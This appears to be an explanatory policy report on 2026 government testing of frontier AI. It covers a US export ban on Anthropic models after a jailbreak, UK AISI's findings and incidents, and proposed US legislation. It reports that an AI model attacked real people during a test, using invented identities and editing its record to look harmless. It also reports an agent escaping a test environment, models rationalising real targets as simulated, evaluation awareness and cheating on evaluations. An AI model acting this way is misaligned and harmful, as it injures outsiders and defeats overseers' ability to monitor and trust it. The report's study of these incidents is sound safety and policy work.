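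The jailbreak also does not explain the whole order, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 has little bearing on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and relied on Anthropic's choice of customers. Two other reported concerns explain the order better. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a separate concern that a Mythos customer, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. Officials may have had evidence for both concerns but have published none.

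### How the ban ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place. Officials therefore restored the model with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if they cared more about who had access than about the jailbreak.

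On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

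### Who tested what

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the withdrawal, is the fullest account of the testing. The table combines it with the company's earlier statement and Lutnick's public remarks.

| Tester | What they examined | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic | Fable 5's original safeguards, before release | No jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities | Anthropic |
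| Amazon researchers | The original safeguards | Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Whether other models could do the same | Less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight tested could exploit the one | Anthropic |
| CAISI researchers | The original and the improved safeguards | Both "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic |
| Commerce's export bureau | The risk of the models reaching the wrong users | Controls no longer needed | Lutnick |

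Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, whose product was in question. On 12 June the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had also seen a demonstration and read a report that it believed lay behind the order, but it did not say who had supplied them. It described the flaws as few, minor and already known. It did not mention until the later account that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, which sounds more serious.

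Anthropic replied that the code was ordinary and that eight models could produce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could still use a Chinese model to get everything in Amazon's report, despite the ban. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

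However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Fable 5's underlying model is much better at hacking than the other eight, and someone who spent a month on the same technique might have got more out of it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A tester could check this by using the technique on Fable 5 in a series of hard hacking tasks and comparing its scores with Mythos 5's. CAISI has the staff and the tasks to do that, but nobody has published such a test.

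During the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's own figures. It also blocks more innocent coding and debugging requests than the old classifier did. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Opus 4.8's safeguards may refuse some of these requests, but most of what the new classifier blocks is probably still available elsewhere. This fits Anthropic's view that the weakness was trivial better than it fits the idea that the repair removed a threat to national security.

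### Did a retest lead to the withdrawal?

A government retest very probably took place before the withdrawal, since Anthropic reported the retest the same day, but it is less clear that the retest was the reason for the withdrawal. Lutnick credited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He wrote in the letter, which Frenkel and Swanson quoted, that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government to address the risks". He did not mention CAISI or a test of the classifier in either remark. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

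In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the ban "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards too. If they held that view on 12 June, it is hard to see how their work supported the ban. If they formed it later, retesting the old safeguards would have given as good a reason to lift the ban as testing the new ones.

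CAISI may also have been limited in what it could do that month. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, as saying that the center was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Ball may have meant the pause in its public reports, or the center may have resumed testing in time for the new classifier. CAISI has published nothing on either set of safeguards. The most likely explanation is that the repair, the retest and Anthropic's promises all helped, and that officials also wanted a way out of a ban that had cut off American companies and allied governments.

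### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". The company called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

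The delay lasted 13 days. Neither side appears to have published a test result explaining why GPT-5.6 needed a limited launch in June or why it was safe to release in July. The government issued no public order, so as far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI was legally free to refuse.

The day after Anthropic's shutdown, an administration official told Axios that no other model yet posed the same threat, but that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. GPT-5.6 was the first well-known test of whether that requirement would be applied.

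### Is this licensing without a statute?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argued in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may have early access, and when it may be released to the public. Congress has not explicitly authorised any of this. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but says the steps together amount to one.

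The description is almost literally true for Anthropic. Lutnick's letter required a licence, and when he withdrew it he said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". For OpenAI, the case rests on an implied threat, which Kessler nearly made explicit. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stayed outside the executive order's process, and that companies now knew it. His answer is the best evidence for Conner's view because he is the official who would use those tools. It also gives the Commerce Department a much larger role than the order does. The Brennan Center pointed out that the order limits Commerce to consulting on the design of the classified tests.

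The ban also got the government commitments that voluntary agreements had not secured. Afterwards, Anthropic promised expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, engineers to work alongside the government's testers, and a large allocation of computing power. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic may have offered the rest willingly. But the government had just shut down the company's main product, so Anthropic was not in a strong position to bargain.

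In other ways, "licensing" is a poor description. A developer whose models are well below Mythos's level apparently needs no permission, and no company is publicly known to have received a final refusal. Ordinary licensing also has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these, which left them worse off than they would have been under a licence. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

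Without published criteria, outsiders also cannot tell whether the government is acting for security reasons or out of a grudge. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of Claude, and in August a judge called the Pentagon's measures in that dispute "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Sacks denied any connection with the export ban. The complaints from at least six companies, the fairly quick settlement and the similar treatment of OpenAI all support his denial. But Conner worries about what the same powers would allow next time, such as holding back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own.

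### The case for acting fast

If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and an attacker can use a working jailbreak within hours of learning it. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, argued that easily broken safeguards on such a model could create risks that would prompt intervention in any other technology. Conner accepts much of this, writing that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

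An is-informed letter suits an emergency. Kessler said such a letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Kessler also said the June letter had no interagency review. Skipping that review saved time, but it also left out the people most likely to ask whether other models could do the same thing.

The need to act quickly justifies the first day or two of the ban much better than the rest. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match what was in the report. Government testers could have repeated that check over the weekend. If they had got the same result, the public case for the ban would have been very weak by Monday, and if they had found something worse, they could have told the company what to fix. Secret intelligence might have justified a longer ban, but officials could have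 shown it to Congress in private. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and offered to meet in a classified setting, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

A statute can allow the government to act quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground a type of aircraft immediately, and those affected can challenge the order afterwards. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for something similar. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they called for a public framework that still lets the government "act quickly when genuine risks arise". They asked the administration what its standards for emergency action were, how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal, and how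 officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended a standing process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, grading their severity and matching the response to the grade. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale with four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. Officials using the scale might have scored it higher, but they would have had to explain why. A scale written by developers is likely to favour them, so the government would need to test findings against it independently.

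The ban also took away a tool that British hospitals, businesses and researchers had been using, according to the MP Al Carns. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. The most damaging effect on government testing may be that companies become less willing to disclose problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the ban could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. A developer that finds a weakness in its own safeguards now has to consider that reporting it could get the product taken off the market the same day.

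## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

UK AISI was among the bodies that tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release, although no British law requires Anthropic or any other developer to submit a model. The institute depends on developers' goodwill even more than CAISI does, because most leading developers are American and British ministers have few ways to put pressure on them. But it has published far more about its tests than the American agencies have, including a long account of one test that went wrong.

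### A research body in a civilian ministry

The British government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more closely on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has no power to approve or block a model. It had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and has grown since. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of the institute's, which would put the institute's budget at about $80 million a year.

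The institute draws on defence and intelligence bodies for secret expertise. It works on hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and on weapons risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute's director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. The institute is a civilian body that runs the tests itself and takes advice from the intelligence agencies, whereas the NSA runs the American scheme for classified hacking tests. Representative Trahan wants an arrangement similar to the British one for America.

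### Access by agreement

*Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's dated list of its posts, describes the collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The institute also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Its testers can get much more access than customers do. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the institute switch off their filters against hacking requests and read their models' full chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it acts or answers.

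In September 2026 this access looked fragile. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI in future. Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

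The White House asked for a temporary delay, and the institute kept some access. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. By late October the institute had also tested Mythos 5.1 with the hacking filters off. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for holding Mythos 5.1 back, since the institute had suspended its riskiest hacking tests after an accident in July. But even a delay can leave too little time for a pre-release test. If the developer launches the day after American officials finish, for example, the British testers have only one day.

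### Findings on hacking

The institute mainly uses two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. In a cyber range, it has to work its way through a simulated network over many steps, as an intruder would.

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of evaluations, reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results by the blog AppSec Adventures, reports that by April 2026 Mythos Preview was solving 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of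 ten attempts.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a similar task, but this doesn't prove that it is weaker than Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, Mythos Preview would finish at least two ahead by chance about 29% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

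The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the simulated attacks, within weeks of the first. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult range. Once the best models can finish a range, it is of little use for measuring how much better the next model is.

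All these scores have errors, some of which make them too low and others too high. The institute found that models do better with more computing power, so a score under a fixed computing limit may be too low. In July it also reported cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Cheating makes a score too high because the model gets credit for a skill it did not use, for example when it looks up an answer.

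That month the institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This agrees with CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. Safeguards on a closed model can keep a new hacking ability from people for roughly the length of this gap, after which they can get it from an open-weight model.

### Chemistry, biology and what the institute holds back

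The *Trends Report* found that models could beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that people without specialist training were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with a model's help as with the internet alone. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. Carrying out a workable plan also takes materials and manual skill.

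The institute's work on biology in 2026 has focused more on safeguards. In October it tested whether developers of open-weight protein models can make them safer by leaving dangerous data out of training. This made the models safer without broadly weakening them, but the effect may not survive further training by someone who has downloaded the model. In February the institute announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, against the best-defended closed models.

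How much the institute publishes seems to depend on the subject. It publishes the hacking scores of named models, but since 2024 it has listed no post devoted to a named frontier model's abilities in chemistry or biology. In its first technical results, in May 2024, it identified the models only by colour. It does not appear to have published a rule for deciding what to release. One plausible reason for the difference is that software makers can take a hacking result as a warning to repair their products, while a high score in a dangerous area of biology would mostly help a would-be attacker choose a model. The institute may also have agreed with developers to limit what it publishes.

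### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. The staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute disclosed the incident a week later in its *Incident Report* (2026).

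The test compared an old cyber range with a new one. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

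| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The other five models had no incidents, but this is also weak evidence of how they usually behave, since they had only about nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaves in one run out of four would have no incidents in nine runs about 8% of the time.

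The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the task, though other runs with correct instructions also went wrong. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute already restricted internet access in all its other evaluations, but it had judged the risk of allowing access acceptable in hacking tests of earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

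A government test can itself cause an incident. Members of the public get a model with its filters on, but the institute's testers took the filters off, set a very hard goal, connected the model to the internet and did not monitor the runs as they happened. Each of the first three choices had a good reason, since a real attacker might have all of them, but together they exposed a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three incidents, which the company had reported in July, in which Claude models broke into real systems because an outside tester had misconfigured its environment.

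The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to the iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after the National Cyber Security Centre helped it tighten security. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them.

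### Did the model think its targets were real?

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute by replaying the attack in a simulation with no internet access. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about its target.

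After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

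A lack of information therefore cannot explain the behaviour, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion let the task continue. They suspect that training rewards models too strongly for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

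Anthropic published its own findings on the same day, 23 October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It agreed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope in nine runs and affected real people. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic had also found, in an earlier incident of its own, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated. It concluded that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed that earlier incident, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate.

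Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason given in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
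| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it found no way to continue. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead.

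The scores also depend heavily on the scenarios. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. Both sets of tests show an improvement, but 30% is a hundred times the institute's figure for the same model. Anthropic and the institute probably counted different things as misconduct, but even so, neither number is a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would misbehave in real use.

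### When a model suspects a test

The institute and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations are that the models were better trained and that they recognised the test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its conduct, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a later Claude model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

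This weakens any inference from tests to real use, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects one in a share *a* of its test runs. It misbehaves at rate *t* in those runs and at rate *u* in the others. The testers measure

a × t + (1 − a) × u

If a model suspects a test in 95% of test runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the others, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1% (5% × 20%). In real use, with no test to suspect, the rate could be close to 20%. Counting only the runs in which the model expresses no suspicion would not solve the problem, because few runs would be left and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

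A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. But Mythos 5 had reasoned much the same way about a real person in July. The researchers therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation, and a bad result in such a test is more informative than a good one.

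More realistic tests would help, and the institute is working on them. But the July test was already about as realistic as a test can be, because part of it was real. Simulations don't put outsiders at risk, but models can recognise them more easily. Hiding the tester's identity is also difficult. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on the institute's own systems. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

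### Germany and Australia

Germany's National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the Chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute of its own. Three weeks later Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperating to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. The British institute grew out of a research taskforce and belongs to a science ministry, while the German decision came from the body that coordinates security policy. That difference could make it easier for the German institute to arrange classified work and harder for it to publish results. It does not appear to have published any tests yet. It will need American companies' consent to test their models, and it may have less to offer them than Britain, which has several years' experience and is home to Google DeepMind.

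Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed in May 2026 to work with UK AISI on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings. It is unclear how much testing for weapons-related risks Australia does itself. Shared methods could help the newer institute avoid some of Britain's mistakes, such as leaving internet access on during a hacking test, but each government would still have to negotiate with developers for early access to models with their safeguards off.

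## The rival bills and commitments of 2026

UK AISI and CAISI can test only what developers agree to give them. In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress wrote several bills that would make outside scrutiny compulsory, partly in response to accidents during testing. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). One of the two models the agent used was an internal prototype, so a law that covered only public releases would not have applied to that model.

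Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility. It would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. A House bill unveiled that week would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

By December, three more detailed proposals had become the leading ones. Hashim and colleagues at the AI policy newsletter Transformer found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The table compares them with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

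| Proposal | Who checks the models | Compulsory? | What can stop a release | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Private verifiers | Yes | A government order | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December | Private verifiers | Yes | Lack of government approval | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, still a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | The Commerce Secretary | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
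| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | No | The developer's own decision | The President and six companies |

### FRONTIER: private verifiers with a government licence

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with Trahan and four other members. The July text puts more duties on bigger developers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in S. 2938, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.
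- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organisation, which the government licenses.

The auditor and the verifier have different jobs. If a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the company ran the tests, and the verifier judges whether the tests and the safeguards are good enough.

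"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

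This standard is looser than it sounds. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million, so a model that brings its users $10 billion in benefits would pass easily. The expected loss would equal the benefits only if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100. The more useful a model is, the more danger the standard allows, including danger to people who never use it. Nobody can yet measure such chances well enough to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

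The verifier must report at least every six months, and each report starts a fixed sequence:

1. The verifier sends the report to the developer and to the new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

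The developer can release models throughout. Penalties of up to $1 million a day (the minimum under S. 2938) apply to failures such as refusing access or missing a report. They do not apply directly to a developer whose verifier finds its safeguards inadequate, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrections.

Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Orders can also lapse or be set aside. Each order must describe the danger with reasonable precision, state what would get it lifted, and identify a fix if there is one. By contrast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave only a general reason in his June letter to Anthropic. However, the Secretary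 needs a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that apply to the case, so a Secretary can avoid this requirement by publishing none.

The July text would also take effect slowly. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. The licensing rules are due within 180 days of enactment, but the first licence has no deadline, so an administration that disliked the system could stall it by licensing nobody. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first such licence came six months after the rules, developers would have until mid-2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until late that year.

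That makes the choice of Under Secretary important. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, who, unlike the department's other under secretaries, would not need Senate confirmation. It also noted that the July text never mentions CAISI, the only part of the department that already tests frontier models. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but could not lower them as training becomes more efficient.

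Trahan published a revised version in November. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, and its rules are now a minimum that states may exceed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking.

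### MONITOR: approval before release

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a larger AI safety package, according to his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. In September he had written that one of the most promising suggestions was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

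Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent verification organisations to examine models, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The two bills would give different results when officials are unsure. Suppose a verifier reports that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, but that the tests were inconclusive. Under FRONTIER, the developer can release the model unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to show from inconclusive tests. Under a licensing system, officials can withhold approval until the developer runs better tests. The best argument for MONITOR is that the developer knows the model best and can usually produce that evidence faster than the government can.

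Licensing would also delay the public release of every covered model, even if none were dangerous. By UK AISI's July estimate, open-weight models match closed ones in hacking after four to seven months, which gives defenders using closed models a head start. A two-month approval process would use up between 29% and 50% of that time. Giving trusted partners early access would reduce this loss.

Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, so a slow official can harm a developer as much as a hostile one. A deadline for decisions and a right of appeal therefore matter more under MONITOR than under FRONTIER. Without them, a licensing law would make permanent the faults critics found in the June export ban.

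Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the prototype. FRONTIER handles such cases better because its verifiers must also assess the risks of developers using their own models internally.

### SAFE: government evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. Jacobs and Maloy had already sponsored the ATOMIC Act on nuclear risks. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

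The discussion draft that followed goes further than either rival, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

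Most of this would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, and UK AISI's hacking tests show how much models can improve in less time. But FRONTIER's verifiers could take even longer to start work. CAISI would also need the time, since it is small and would have to put skilled teams inside every leading developer.

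### The White House Accord and its auditors

The administration has taken a faster, voluntary route. The accord's title uses the administration's new term for AI (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

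On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord includes Meta, which had no testing agreement with CAISI in May, but not Microsoft, which has one.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit had started.

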